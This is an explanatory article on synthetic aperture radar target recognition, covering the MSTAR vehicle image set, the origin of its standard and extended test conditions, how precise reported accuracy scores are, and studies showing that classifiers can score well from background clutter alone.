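# Standard and extended operating conditions as tests of radar target recognition

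## How does radar recognise a vehicle, and which conditions change the image?

Automatic target recognition (ATR) uses an algorithm to assign a detected object to a class, such as a model of tank. Armed forces want it for synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes gathered along the sensor's path into a detailed image of the ground. SAR works at night and through cloud, but its images are hard to read. *End-to-End ATR Leveraging Deep Learning* (Masarik, Kreucher and colleagues, 2022) describes a shortage of analysts to read them.

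Most published programs for recognising military vehicles by radar are tested on one public set of images from the 1990s. The set is known as MSTAR, after the US research programme that produced it, Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (1995–1999). Under the standard operating condition (SOC), a program trains on images from a radar pointing 17° below the horizontal and is tested on images from 15°, with nearly everything else the same. Under an extended operating condition (EOC), the test images differ substantially from the training images in the radar's angle, the build of the vehicle, the position of its turret, or how much of the vehicle the radar can reach. Programs score very high on the standard test but often lose accuracy on the extended ones. Interpreting these scores requires knowing what a radar image of a vehicle consists of and how easily it changes.

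### From echoes to an image

A radar sends out a pulse and times the echo. The pulse travels out and back at the speed of light, c, so an echo that returns after a time T comes from a distance of cT/2. The delay gives only the distance, so if two objects are equally far away, one to the left and one to the right, their echoes return at the same moment and merge.

The aircraft's movement lets the radar separate two objects whose echoes merge. As the aircraft flies, the distance to one object shrinks while the distance to the other grows, so the merged echo changes in a way that depends on where each object lies. Armin Doerry, a radar engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, explains in Sandia Lab News' *Sandia uses sophisticated synthetic aperture radar to collect information about military vehicles* (2001) that the processing tracks these changes over many pulses to separate the objects.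 The technique is called "synthetic aperture" because the stretch of flight path acts as one very long antenna. A real antenna of that size would be impractical. In an example from NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?*, a satellite radar with a wavelength of about 5 cm would need an antenna some 4,250 m long to resolve 10 m on the ground.

The smallest separation a radar image can show along the beam (in range) is c/2B, where c is the speed of light and B is the signal's bandwidth. MSTAR's radar used a bandwidth of about 600 MHz, which gives 25 cm. Across the beam (in cross-range), the smallest separation is λ/2Δθ, where λ is the wavelength and Δθ is the angle, in radians, through which the line of sight turns while the radar gathers its pulses. MSTAR used X band, with a wavelength of about 3 cm, so a resolution of one foot (30 cm) requires a turn of 0.05 radians, or about three degrees,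 and each image combines the views across that angle.

### What a target chip contains

Recognition programs mostly work on a target chip, a small image cut out around one vehicle, rather than on the whole scene. In MSTAR, a chip is usually 128 by 128 pixels, which is large enough to hold both the vehicle and its shadow, according to Masarik and colleagues.

The vehicle shows up mainly as a cluster of bright spots. At a wavelength of 3 cm, a smooth steel plate reflects like a mirror, so it sends the wave away from the radar unless it faces the radar squarely. Where three plates meet at right angles, the wave bounces from one to the next and returns the way it came, over a wide range of directions. Two plates do the same over a narrower range. The Alaska Satellite Facility describes how this effect also makes buildings and bridges appear as bright spots. A point on the vehicle that returns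 a strong echo is called a scattering centre, and a tank has many of them, for instance where the turret meets the deck or the hull side meets the ground.

The vehicle blocks the beam from reaching the ground behind it, so no echo returns from there and the image shows a dark patch called the radar shadow. The shadow's outline depends on the vehicle's height and profile, so it gives information that the bright spots do not.

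The rest of the chip is clutter, the return from the ground and the objects around the target. A field of grass looks grainy because each pixel covers many small reflectors, whose echoes add up in some places and cancel in others. This grain is called speckle. It is easy to mistake for noise, but NASA notes that, unlike noise, speckle repeats under identical conditions, which matters for test design.

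### Why a few degrees matter

The depression angle is the angle below the horizontal at which the radar points at the target. Some papers instead give the elevation or grazing angle, which is effectively equal over flat ground at these distances. The aspect angle, or azimuth, is the direction from which the radar illuminates the vehicle, anywhere in a full circle around its front, sides and rear.

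Depression angle matters because SAR places every echo by its distance. The top of a turret is closer to an aircraft overhead than the ground directly beneath it, so its echo arrives earlier and appears too close to the radar in the image. This effect is called layover. Natural Resources Canada's *Radar Image Distortions* explains it with mountains, whose summits "lay over" their bases, but the same geometry applies to a gun barrel. A chip therefore differs from a plan view, because a point's height shifts its position in the image. Doerry writes in *3-D Target Location from Stereoscopic SAR Images* that where a raised point lands depends on the depression angle, the bearing of the target and the squint, which is how far forward or backward of sideways the antenna points. A steeper view increases layover and shortens the shadow.

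Rotation does something less orderly. It can switch bright spots on and off, in at least three ways.

In the usual mathematical model of scattering centres, set out in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020), the echo from a flat side panel falls off as sin(u)/u, with u = 2πL sin(δ)/λ, where L is the panel's length, δ is the angle by which it is turned away from face-on, and λ is the wavelength. The echo first drops to zero at u = π, which means sin δ = λ/2L. For a 2 m panel and a 3 cm wavelength, that angle is less than half a degree. The image shows a bright line if the radar's three-degree swing includes the face-on direction, but the line disappears if the vehicle is turned a few degrees further.

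Echoes from neighbouring scattering centres also interfere with each other. Suppose two centres are 15 cm apart across the beam, too close for the image to separate. If the vehicle turns by about three degrees, one centre moves 7.5 mm farther from the radar relative to the other, which adds 15 mm to the round trip. That is half a wavelength, so echoes that reinforced each other before the turn now cancel. A turret or stowage box can also block the beam from fittings behind it, and different fittings are blocked as the vehicle turns.

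*Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (El-Darymli, Gill and colleagues, 2016) lists this sensitivity to very small changes of pose and configuration among the features that distinguish SAR images from photographs. It can make recognition harder because images of one vehicle model can vary so much that they overlap with those of another. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as more variation within a class and possibly less separation between classes.

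One remedy is to collect images from all sides. Sandia Lab News reported an exercise in New Mexico in which a Twin Otter aircraft made hundreds of passes over 17 military vehicles in about three weeks and collected nearly a terabyte of data. Such images make up the reference library, the stored or learned examples of each class that a program compares with a new image.

### From the scene to a name

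A complete ATR system has to find the vehicles in a scene that may cover a square kilometre or more before it can identify them. Zhou and colleagues trace the classic design to the Lincoln Laboratory in 1993. A fast prescreener marks every place that might hold a target, a discriminator removes the false alarms, and a classifier identifies what remains. Their survey, like much of the recent literature, groups the prescreener and the discriminator together as detection.

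Masarik and colleagues use a typical prescreener. For each pixel, it divides the average power in a small window by the average power in a surrounding ring, and flags the pixel if the ratio exceeds a threshold. The threshold is chosen so that clutter causes false alarms at a fixed rate. In one scene, an open field with four vehicles and a group of trees, the prescreener flagged the vehicles and five patches of trees. A neural network then discarded the trees.

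MSTAR tests normally skip all of this and score only classification. Each chip has a vehicle in the middle, and the program has to pick one of the classes it has learned. Accuracy is the share of chips it names correctly. Masarik and colleagues attribute this focus partly to the difficulty of classification and partly to the data, which came as chips already known to contain vehicles. The arrangement is convenient, but the score cannot fall because a prescreener misses a vehicle or lets a rock through. The tests also leave out confusers, which are vehicles that belong to none of the trained classes, because a program forced to choose a class would always name them wrongly. The Sandia system, by contrast, could answer "unknown".

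*The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, describes a test package from the US Air Force Research Laboratory and shows how many non-targets a classifier might face. A prescreener run over MSTAR's 100 clutter scenes produced 1,160 chips that looked like targets. Of these, 345 showed isolated man-made objects such as small buildings, and 310 showed trees, rocks and similar objects.

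Many early classifiers used template matching. They compared the chip with stored patterns for each class, often one for every few degrees of aspect, and output the class of the best match. A nearest-neighbour classifier compares the chip, or a list of measurements taken from it, with individual training examples and takes its label from the closest one or few. Neural networks, which have dominated since the 2010s, store no explicit patterns. Instead, training adjusts millions of internal weights until the network's outputs agree with the labels of the training chips. All of these methods depend on the reference library, and none is guaranteed to work on images unlike those in it.

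### The MSTAR images

The public data come from two collections, one near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and one at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996. Both used the same Sandia X-band radar at one-foot resolution. Each vehicle was imaged from all sides, typically with 190 to 300 image chips per depression angle, so neighbouring views are one or two degrees apart.

The data include ten vehicle classes. A serial number identifies each physical vehicle, and a class may contain several vehicles. Wise and colleagues list them as follows.

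| Type | What it is | Serial numbers | Depression angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2S1 | Self-propelled howitzer | 1 | 15°, 17°, 30°, 45° |
| BMP2 | Infantry fighting vehicle | 3 | 15°, 17° |
| BRDM2 | Armoured scout car | 1 | 15°, 17°, 30°, 45° |
| BTR60 | Wheeled troop carrier | 1 | 15°, 17° |
| BTR70 | Wheeled troop carrier | 1 | 15°, 17° |
| D7 | Bulldozer | 1 | 15°, 17° |
| T62 | Tank | 1 | 15°, 17° |
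| T72 | Tank | 11 | 15°, 17°; one vehicle also 30°, 45° |
| ZIL131 | Truck | 1 | 15°, 17° |
| ZSU23/4 | Self-propelled anti-aircraft gun | 1 | 15°, 17°, 30°, 45° |

The gaps in this table limit what anyone can test. Eight of the ten types are represented by a single vehicle, so a program trained to recognise the T62 has only learned to recognise one particular T62. Only four types have images at 30° and 45°. Images with articulation (a change in the position of a movable part such as a turret or hatch) exist only at those two steeper angles.

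Published sizes for the data set differ because some counts leave out SLICY, a metal test object made of simple shapes that most researchers ignore. Wise and colleagues count 17,096 target chips, while Zhou and colleagues give 14,557 images. The difference of 2,539 is exactly the number of SLICY chips.

Researchers still rely on two collections from the mid-1990s. New airborne images are expensive because each set requires an aircraft, a radar and a field full of vehicles. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, an article about a later set of simulated and measured images, gives this cost as the most likely explanation for the continued use of the older collections.

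### When the images in use differ from the images in training

An operating condition is any property of the target, sensor or environment that affects the image and so may affect recognition. Target conditions include the vehicle's build, the parts bolted to it and the position of its turret. Sensor conditions include depression angle and resolution. Environmental conditions include the ground, nearby objects and anything that hides part of the vehicle.

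A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in the training data and those in which the system is used. In MSTAR, for example, the T72 with serial number 132 is plain, while the one with serial number 812 carries fuel drums. A program trained only on chips of 132 has no T72 with drums in its library. The drums can add bright spots and change the shadow, so the program may find a better match for 812 in another class, even though it is still a T72.

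Let x be the image and y the class. Training chips come from a distribution p(x, y) and the chips in use from q(x, y), and there is a shift whenever p and q differ. They can differ in how each class looks, p(x | y), as with the fuel drums, or in how common each class is, p(y), even if every vehicle looks the same as before.

Wise and colleagues built both sorts of condition into their package, in which the program only has to detect whether a chip contains a target. The initial training set is deliberately limited: 72 chips of T72 number 132 at 17°, and 72 chips of uniform natural ground such as grass. Of the ten "missions" that follow, one uses similar conditions. Others introduce different T72s, and two of these differ only in the share of chips that contain targets, which is 60% in one and 30% in the other. The hardest mission includes several types of combat vehicle among isolated man-made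 objects, with SLICY, a truck and a bulldozer as confusers.

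## Where did the standard and extended conditions come from?

The MSTAR programme was sorting tests by operating condition well before Wise and colleagues packaged its data. The programme set out to build a working recognition system, though most researchers now know MSTAR as a set of images. The Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA, paid for it, and Wright Laboratory, an Air Force laboratory in Ohio, managed it. Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues (1995), in *Feature and Extractor Evaluation Concepts for Automatic Target Recognition (ATR)*, give its goals as robust recognition of large numbers of targets, including articulated, occluded and variously configured ones. Wissinger, Ristroph and colleagues (1999), in *MSTAR's extensible search engine and model-based inferencing toolkit*, still described the aim as identifying vehicles in "highly unconstrained imaging scenarios". A test in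 which little changes except a two-degree shift in the radar's angle could not show whether the system met those goals.

### A system that predicts what the radar should see

MSTAR's system was model-based, unlike a template matcher. It stored a three-dimensional model of each vehicle and used it during recognition to compute how the vehicle would appear on radar. *Moving and stationary target acquisition and recognition (MSTAR) model-based automatic target recognition* (Diemunsch and Wissinger, 1998) describes this as a cycle of hypothesis and test.

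When a chip contains an unknown vehicle, the Search module supplies a hypothesis, such as a T72 facing north-east with its turret turned 30° to the left. The Predict module sets the T72 model to that pose and computes the features it would produce at the flight's depression angle. These features include bright peaks, texture, the shadow region and the vehicle's dimensions. The Extract module measures the same features in the real chip, and the Match module scores how well the two sets agree. Search uses the score to choose the next hypothesis, perhaps the same tank with its turret straight or a BMP2 in the same pose.

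This design is attractive because it avoids storing a large number of images. If a template library has one image for every 5° of aspect (72 images), at four depression angles, with 12 turret positions and five optional fittings that may each be present or absent (32 combinations), one tank needs 72 × 4 × 12 × 32 = 110,592 templates. Someone has to measure or simulate every one. Dudgeon (1998), in the Lincoln Laboratory report *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, calls it onerous to measure, store and model such variations in combination. A model with a movable turret and removable fittings can generate any of these views when the search needs it.

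Prediction reduces storage but increases computing time, because the search still involves the same combinations. In the 1995 plan, Search requested only the features it needed and could first get an estimate of how much computation they would need. The model also has to be accurate. A T72 model without fuel drums cannot predict the echo from a drum, and because a shift of a few millimetres can make two echoes cancel, even a careful model will get some bright spots wrong. Measured templates include such details, at least for the vehicle and angles that the radar recorded. Dudgeon accordingly writes that template correlation can give good results for known signatures on a statistically even background, given enough contrast and enough pixels on the target (usually 50 to 100), requirements that are close to the standard condition.

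Ross and colleagues also sorted everything that shapes an image into three groups. They call depression and squint "known factors", because the recogniser is given both values at the start. The vehicle's type and orientation are "class factors", which the recogniser has to determine. Dents, minor articulations and detector noise are "noise factors", which it isn't given and doesn't try to determine.

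This helps to explain why a change of depression angle affects the two designs so differently. When the angle is 30°, a model-based system uses that figure in its prediction. A template matcher may have the same figure, but it doesn't help if the library holds only images taken at 17°. A turned turret is harder for both designs because neither receives the turret's position along with the image.

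### The list of 1996

Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) wrote the programme's tutorial on these variations, *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, and illustrated it with simulated images. They argued that a model-based system can handle a wide range of targets and viewing conditions without retraining, whereas one that relies on measured examples is limited to the conditions in its library. To provide evidence for this, the programme would develop and test its algorithms under the extended conditions, in the hope of showing robust recognition in realistic battlefield scenes.

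The list contains the full circle of aspect angles, a range of depression angles, squint, articulation, configuration, obscuration and variation within a class. Articulation moves some scattering centres relative to the others, and changing the configuration adds or removes scattering centres. Variation within a class means differences between vehicles that share a name, such as successive versions of the T72.

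A tree between the radar and a vehicle obscures the vehicle by blocking the beam, which is called occlusion. A tree behind the vehicle can also obscure it through layover, in which the top of the tree appears closer to the radar than its base. At a depression angle of 30°, the top of a 10 m tree appears 10 × tan 30° = 5.8 m closer along the ground, so if the tree is 5 m behind a tank, its upper branches can appear over the tank in the image.

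The list suited the programme's approach because a model can represent nearly every item on it with a setting, such as an angle, a turret position, or whether a part is present. The conditions are still realistic, since crews do turn turrets and park under trees. But the list doesn't include confusers or changes in the ground, such as snow or mud. Both are harder to represent by adjusting a model of a tank, and Dudgeon points out that developers may not know enough about a confuser to model it.

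Much of the measured data was collected after the list appeared. The first collection contributed only 15° and 17° images to the public set. The second took place five months after the tutorial appeared and added the images taken at steeper angles and those of articulated vehicles.

### How a simple classifier responds

John Mossing and Timothy Ross studied the effect of such changes in *Evaluation of SAR ATR Algorithm Performance Sensitivity to MSTAR Extended Operating Conditions* (1998). They used a baseline classifier that chooses the template with the smallest mean squared error. If xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i in the chip, tᵢ the brightness of the same pixel in the template, and N the number of pixels, the error is

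(1/N) Σ (xᵢ − tᵢ)²

The classifier computes this for each template and outputs the class of the one with the lowest value.

A small example shows why this classifier is sensitive to the extended conditions. Suppose the template contains a spot of brightness a on a dark background. If the test vehicle lacks the fitting that produces the spot, the sum grows by a². If the spot moves, even by one pixel, the sum grows by a² at the old position and a² at the new one, which is twice the increase from a missing spot. A turned turret moves several spots at once, and the sum may then be larger than it is for another vehicle's template.

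Mossing and Ross varied the conditions singly and in combination. Tests that change one condition at a time are easier to interpret, but they can miss interactions. For instance, a turned turret may hide a fitting added by a change of configuration. Testing every combination soon requires many more tests, though. Six conditions with two settings each give 2⁶ = 64 combinations, compared with seven tests for a baseline and six single changes. Mossing and Ross warned that their tests did not cover the real battlefield problem.

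### Evaluation inside the programme

Under the 1995 plan, contractors would evaluate their own modules and the government would run independent evaluations. Ross and Mossing (1999), in *MSTAR evaluation methodology*, reviewed three years of this work and listed a more mature understanding of independence among its results. Independence matters because a developer who has the test images can adjust a threshold, drop a feature or refine a vehicle model until the score rises. The score then overstates how well the system will do on images that weren't used for tuning.

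The evaluators also wanted to measure extensibility, which is how readily a system takes on new targets and conditions. Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues (1997), in *Extensibility and other model-based ATR evaluation concepts*, introduced it as an aspect of performance, alongside accuracy, robustness and utility. Their immediate reason was that they needed a way to evaluate a model-driven system.

An evaluator of a template matcher compares two sets of conditions, those in the training images and those in the test images. A model-based system adds a third set, the conditions its models can represent. For example, a T72 model with a movable turret covers turned turrets even if its developers never had a measured image of one. If the model-based system succeeds on turned turrets, it does so because its model predicted them well enough, whereas a template matcher trained on straight turrets succeeds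 on the same chips because turning the turret left enough of the image unchanged. Even if the two systems scored equally, an evaluator would have different grounds for confidence about the next untested condition.

Ross and colleagues listed efficiency, scalability and what they called synthetic trainability separately, as costs. The separation is useful because accuracy on a fixed list of classes doesn't measure how much work it takes to add another. A system could recognise a new tank accurately and still be impractical if each new vehicle took too much work to model.

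### From evaluation scheme to public benchmark

The public release filled seven CDs in four packages: one of clutter, one of T72 variants and two of assorted targets. It covered only part of the 1996 list. Wise and colleagues label each vehicle in the release by its condition, which makes it possible to compare the release with the list.

| Condition in the 1996 list | What the public target chips contain |
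|---|---|
| Aspect angle | Views from all sides of each vehicle |
| Depression angle | 15° and 17° for every type; 30° and 45° for four types |
| Squint | Not among the listed target variations |
| Articulation | One BRDM2, one T72 and one ZSU23/4, at 30° and 45° only |
| Configuration | Fuel drums on the T62 and five T72s; reactive armour (explosive protective blocks) on one of those T72s |
| Obscuration | None listed |
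| Variation within a class | Three BMP2s and eleven T72s, eight of which are version variants |

Anyone who wanted to test occlusion on these chips therefore had to simulate it.

In *Standard SAR ATR Evaluation Experiments Using the MSTAR Public Release Data Set* (1998), Ross, Worrell and colleagues suggested general principles for experiments on the new public data and reported an experiment that followed them. Later papers often cite it as the source of both the ten-class split and the extended splits used in the public tests, but that credits it with too much. The extended conditions go back at least to Keydel and colleagues in 1996. The ten classes are all the vehicle types in the release, without the test object SLICY, and Mahalanobis, Ortiz and Vijaya Kumar already described the data as "10-Class" in the title of a 1999 paper. The present extended tests are probably best understood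 as the comparisons that the released images happen to allow.

Even the ten-class test can be run with different sets of vehicles. With one vehicle per class, including BMP2 number 9563 and T72 number 132, the counts published by Wise and colleagues add up to 2,747 training chips at 17° and 2,425 test chips at 15°. With all three BMP2s and the three T72s that are not version variants, the totals rise to 3,671 and 3,203.

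University researchers took up the data quickly. In October 2003 the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the successor to Wright Laboratory, compiled a bibliography of about 150 entries, *Publications involving the MSTAR Public Release Data*. Some groups adopted the programme's vocabulary as well as its images. Bhanu and Jones, in *Increasing the Discrimination of SAR Recognition Models*, worked on "extended operating conditions", by which they meant articulation, occlusion and configuration variants. They described each vehicle by the positions and strengths of its scattering centres, and tried to reduce confusion by penalising features that several vehicles share. Other groups chose a smaller problem, such as Sun, Liu and colleagues at the University of Florida, who classified three vehicle types by combining many small neural networks.

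The new users changed what the tests compared. Keydel and colleagues had presented the extended conditions as ones where prediction from models should beat stored examples. Many of the methods in AFRL's bibliography, such as correlation filters, support vector machines and neural networks, learn from example images. When researchers run only such methods on the extended tests, they rank them under conditions that the programme expected to be difficult for all of them. The ranking may still be informative, but it leaves out the comparison between models and stored examples that motivated the list of extended conditions.

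The tests also lost their independence, because researchers received the test images, with the correct answers, on the same discs as the training images. Wise and colleagues caution that their package contains "completely unsequestered data", so the laboratory kept nothing back for a blind test. A public benchmark of this kind relies on each researcher not to misuse the test images.

In 1998 Dudgeon had recommended a more elaborate, nested set of standard problems of increasing complexity. He also warned that running algorithms over a large data set may give little insight into situations the data do not contain. By 2003 there was also dissatisfaction at DARPA, where Steve Welby remarked that static problems had become less relevant to the ones the military faced. Wise and colleagues responded with a test package that presents chips one at a time and gives the correct answer after each decision,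 so that a system can adapt as conditions change.

But the old data limited the new format. The ten ready-made missions use only depression angles from 15° to 17°, so they must leave out articulation. By 15 January 2004 the package had been downloaded 41 times from the laboratory's site and 295 times from a software exchange, and Wise and colleagues knew of two forthcoming papers that used it. Most researchers kept using the fixed split between 17° and 15°, on which neural networks now score around 99%.

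## What does a score of 99% under the standard condition show?

A score of 99.1% on the larger version of the standard test means the program classified 3,174 chips correctly and 29 incorrectly. How impressive that is depends on how much the test chips differ from the training chips and on which part of each chip the program used.

### The protocol and its two sizes

The program learns ten classes from the chips at 17° and has to assign one of them to every chip at 15°, so random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

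The two common versions of the test differ only in whether they include one BMP2 and one T72 or three of each. In the larger version, all six vehicles appear in both training and testing. The following totals are sums of the counts that Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf give for each serial number.

| Class | Larger set, training | Larger set, test | Smaller set, training | Smaller set, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
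| BMP2 | 698 | 587 | 233 | 195 |
| T72 | 691 | 582 | 232 | 196 |
| BTR70 | 233 | 196 | 233 | 196 |
| BTR60 | 256 | 195 | 256 | 195 |
| 2S1 | 299 | 274 | 299 | 274 |
| BRDM2 | 298 | 274 | 298 | 274 |
| D7 | 299 | 274 | 299 | 274 |
| T62 | 299 | 273 | 299 | 273 |
| ZIL131 | 299 | 274 | 299 | 274 |
| ZSU23/4 | 299 | 274 | 299 | 274 |
| Total | 3,671 | 3,203 | 2,747 | 2,425 |

Papers do not always state which size they use, but readers can tell from the BMP2 row. For example, *SAR ATR under Limited Training Data Via MobileNetV3* (2023) describes its targets as having different serial numbers but lists 233 BMP2 training chips, the count for one vehicle.

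The choice of test set affects the score. BMP2s and T72s make up 36% of the test chips in the larger set but 16% in the smaller one, so the same rate of confusion between these two classes lowers accuracy more than twice as much in the larger set. Across the methods that Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf surveyed, accuracy averaged 96.5% on the larger set and 99.1% on the smaller. They regard the smaller set as easier, which is plausible because a program needs to learn only one vehicle of each model. However, the two averages come from different lists of methods. The survey also found more than 17 variants of the standard test in the literature, including those with only three classes.

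### What training and test have in common

Every vehicle in the test set also appears in the training set, at the same site and imaged by the same radar. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe all the scenes as flat grassland.

The aspect angles are also close, with a training chip of the same vehicle usually within a degree of each test chip. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, calls chips at neighbouring aspects near-duplicates, and so never splits them between training and test at random.

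The two-degree change in depression angle affects the length of a vehicle's radar shadow much more than its layover. Over flat ground, a vehicle 2.3 m tall casts a shadow 2.3/tan 17° = 7.5 m long at 17° and 8.6 m long at 15°, an increase of 14%. Layover makes the top of the same vehicle appear 70 cm too close to the radar at 17° and 62 cm too close at 15°, a difference of about 9 cm, which is well below the radar's resolution.

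Brightness is less stable. Suppose one scattering centre sits 22 cm directly above another, so that the image cannot separate them. Going from 17° to 15° changes the difference between their distances to the radar by 22 × (sin 17° − sin 15°) = 0.74 cm, or about 1.5 cm for the round trip. That is half a wavelength, so a bright spot can vanish, just as it can when the vehicle turns. The standard test therefore requires some tolerance of changing bright spots, but only where the outline, the shadow and most of the spots are nearly where they were in training.

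Banas, Hill and colleagues, in *Novel view synthesis with compressed sensing as data augmentation for SAR ATR*, found that the similarity of the training and test sets gave an "overly optimistic" evaluation. They kept the usual 3,203 test chips but replaced the training chips with images simulated from three-dimensional models of the vehicles. The A-ConvNets network, which scores about 99% when trained on the measured chips, then had a median accuracy of 47.7%. The drop came partly from the lack of real echoes and partly from missing views, since the simulated set contained only 50 chips per class, bunched around ten directions. Still, it shows that the test chips are not easy in themselves and that the high scores depend on training chips that closely resemble them.

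### How scores rose to 99%

Scores on the ten-class test rose quickly once researchers applied convolutional neural networks to it. Such a network passes small filters over the image to pick out local patterns, then combines these into larger patterns. It learns the filters from the training chips. According to *Modern Approaches in Deep Learning for SAR ATR*, by Wilmanski, Kreucher and Lauer, the first published result from a deep network of this type appears to be David Morgan's in 2015, with a score of nearly 93%. A year later Wilmanski and colleagues kept Morgan's design, changed how the network learned, and reached between 97.5% and 98.5% on the larger set.

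Many of their network's errors were of one kind. In the run for which they give details, it made 84 mistakes, and 30 of them were BMP2s that it called T72s. It never called a T72 a BMP2. In another run, with a different training procedure, BMP2s called T72s accounted for 54 of 109 mistakes. An overall percentage doesn't show this confusion, which matters to a user because the BMP2 is an infantry carrier and the T72 is a tank.

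Also in 2016, *Target Classification Using the Deep Convolutional Networks for SAR Images*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, introduced A-ConvNets and reported an average accuracy of 99% on ten classes. This left later methods little room for improvement. *New SAR target recognition based on YOLO and very deep multi-canonical correlation* (2021) lists A-ConvNets at 99.13%, an older support vector machine at 90%, and newer methods between 99.5% and 99.7%.

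Shaya tested two much larger networks on the larger set, and both scored 99.1%. ConvNeXt-Small was first trained on ordinary photographs, while SARATR-X was first trained to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images. Ten years of new designs and much more radar data have therefore made almost no visible difference on this test.

The scores also depend on details that have little to do with the design. A-ConvNets reached only 95.7% when Li and colleagues trained it from scratch on chips converted to JPEG. That is more than three points below its published score, a gap several times as large as the improvements over it claimed in newer papers.

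### How precise is 99.1%?

If each chip were an independent trial, the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n chips would be

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.991 × 0.009/3,203) ≈ 0.0017.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±0.3 percentage points, or roughly 98.8% to 99.4%. On the smaller set of 2,425 chips, the interval is about ±0.4 points. The gap between a method at 99.13% and one at 99.51% would be 12 chips out of 3,203, which is too few to establish that the second method is better. Because both methods are tested on the same chips, a fairer comparison would look only at the chips that one method gets right and the other gets wrong. That requires results for each chip, which a table of accuracies does not include.

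The chips are not independent trials, either, because neighbouring views resemble each other and a problem with one is likely to affect the next. In *Deep Learning for End-to-End Automatic Target Recognition from Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, Furukawa (2018) found that the radar shadow of another object falls across five test chips of the BTR60, all within six degrees of aspect. Furukawa left these five out and scored 2,409 out of 2,420, or 99.55%. If the network had named all five wrongly, the score on the full set would have been 99.34%, so one object on the ground could have changed the result by about a fifth of a percentage point.

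If the chips come in groups of five neighbours and the correlation between errors within a group is 0.5, the variance is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large, and the interval widens by a factor of √3, to about ±0.6 points. The group size and correlation are made up for illustration, and estimating them properly would require a chip-by-chip list of errors.

Training adds a separate source of variation. Networks start from random weights and are trained on the chips in random order, so two runs of the same program give different results. Shaya's three runs of each network had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, which measures only this variation, not the sampling error. In Wilmanski and colleagues' experiments, test accuracy varied by about a point between passes through the training data, even after it had stopped improving. The same network reached only 89–92% with a different rule for adjusting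 the weights.

If researchers track the test score during training and report the highest one, the test is no longer independent of the tuning. Shaya avoided this by setting aside a tenth of the training chips, choosing the best point in training with those, and using the test set only once. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf suggest a new set of test chips with unpublished labels as a further safeguard.

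Most classes contain a single vehicle, so even a correctly computed confidence interval would apply only to further image chips of those vehicles under the same conditions.

### How much of the score survives without the vehicle?

A program trained to separate ten sets of chips will use any difference between the sets, and they differ in more than the vehicle. According to Shaya, Schumacher and Rosenbach showed early on, in *ATR of battlefield targets by SAR* (2004), that several recognition methods reached high scores by using clutter that MSTAR's training and test images share.

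Shaya measured the effect on all ten classes with modern networks. The procedure sets a square in the middle of every chip to zero, in both training and test, which removes the vehicle. The square is the same size in every chip, so it doesn't reveal the vehicle's size. With a square of 96 by 96 pixels, which leaves only a frame 16 pixels wide, ConvNeXt-Small still classified 73.3% of the test chips correctly. With a square of 64 by 64 pixels the figure was 74.9%, so most of the useful information was not in the ground right beside the vehicle.

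Shadow in the frame may explain some of the 73.3%, but probably not most of it. At MSTAR's pixel spacing of about 20 cm, the larger square reaches just under 10 m from the centre of the chip. A truck 2.5 m tall casts a shadow more than 8 m long at 17°, so if the truck's far end is 3 m from the centre, the tip of the shadow could reach the frame. Shaya also trained a small network with the central 112 by 112 pixels removed, leaving only a strip eight pixels wide at the edge. The network scored 39.9%, four times what guessing would give.

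To explain how grass can indicate the type of vehicle, Li and colleagues point to the ratio between the average brightness of the vehicle and that of the ground around it. This ratio differs between classes in much the same way at 17° and at 15°. The height, density and water content of the vegetation affect how strongly the ground reflects, so the ratio may differ because each vehicle stood on a slightly different piece of field. Shaya notes that the details of the collection that could confirm this are not public.

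Li and colleagues tested their explanation by rescaling the clutter in each chip so that the ratio no longer differed systematically between classes. The networks then relied less on clutter, but the larger ones still used it to some extent. Because rescaling changes the ground's brightness but not its texture, the researchers concluded that large networks can also learn the texture.

### The vehicle alone is also enough

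Shaya's opposite experiment kept the central 64 by 64 pixels and set everything outside them to zero. ConvNeXt-Small then scored 98.5%, only 0.6 points less than with the whole chip. So the background is not necessary for a high score, and the 73.3% does not show that networks cannot recognise the vehicles.

However, a square of 64 pixels is about 13 m across, while the hull of a T72 is about 7 m long, so the square also contains a good deal of ground and part of the shadow. Shaya reports that in 2018 Marjolein Heiligers and Albert Huizing cut more tightly, separating vehicle, shadow and clutter by their outlines. Their network reached 97.2% from the vehicle alone, 77.0% from the shadow alone and 97.6% from whole chips. The result for the vehicle alone makes it unlikely that the grass left in the square explains much of the 98.5%.

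The two percentages measure how much information each part of the chip provides to a network given only that part. They are not shares of the 99.1%, since they add up to more than 100%. The vehicle and the background can each identify the same chip, and a network trained on both may use either or a mix of the two.

Finding out what such a network uses requires training it on whole chips and then altering them. Belloni and colleagues did this in a study that Shaya summarises. Removing the clutter lowered their trained classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%, and hiding the target lowered it to 27%. The 33% is compatible with Shaya's 98.5% because Shaya's network was trained without the background and learned to classify from the vehicle, while Belloni's was trained with the background and came to depend on it.

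Li and colleagues put a number on this reliance with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the clutter C, the target T and the shadow H. Let v be the score that the network gives to the correct class when it sees only certain regions, with faint random noise in place of the others. The contribution of the clutter is the average change in v when it joins the regions already visible:

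φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,H) − v(H)] + ⅓[v(C,T,H) − v(T,H)]

The weights come from the six possible orders of the three regions. Clutter comes first in two, last in two, and second in two, once after the target and once after the shadow.

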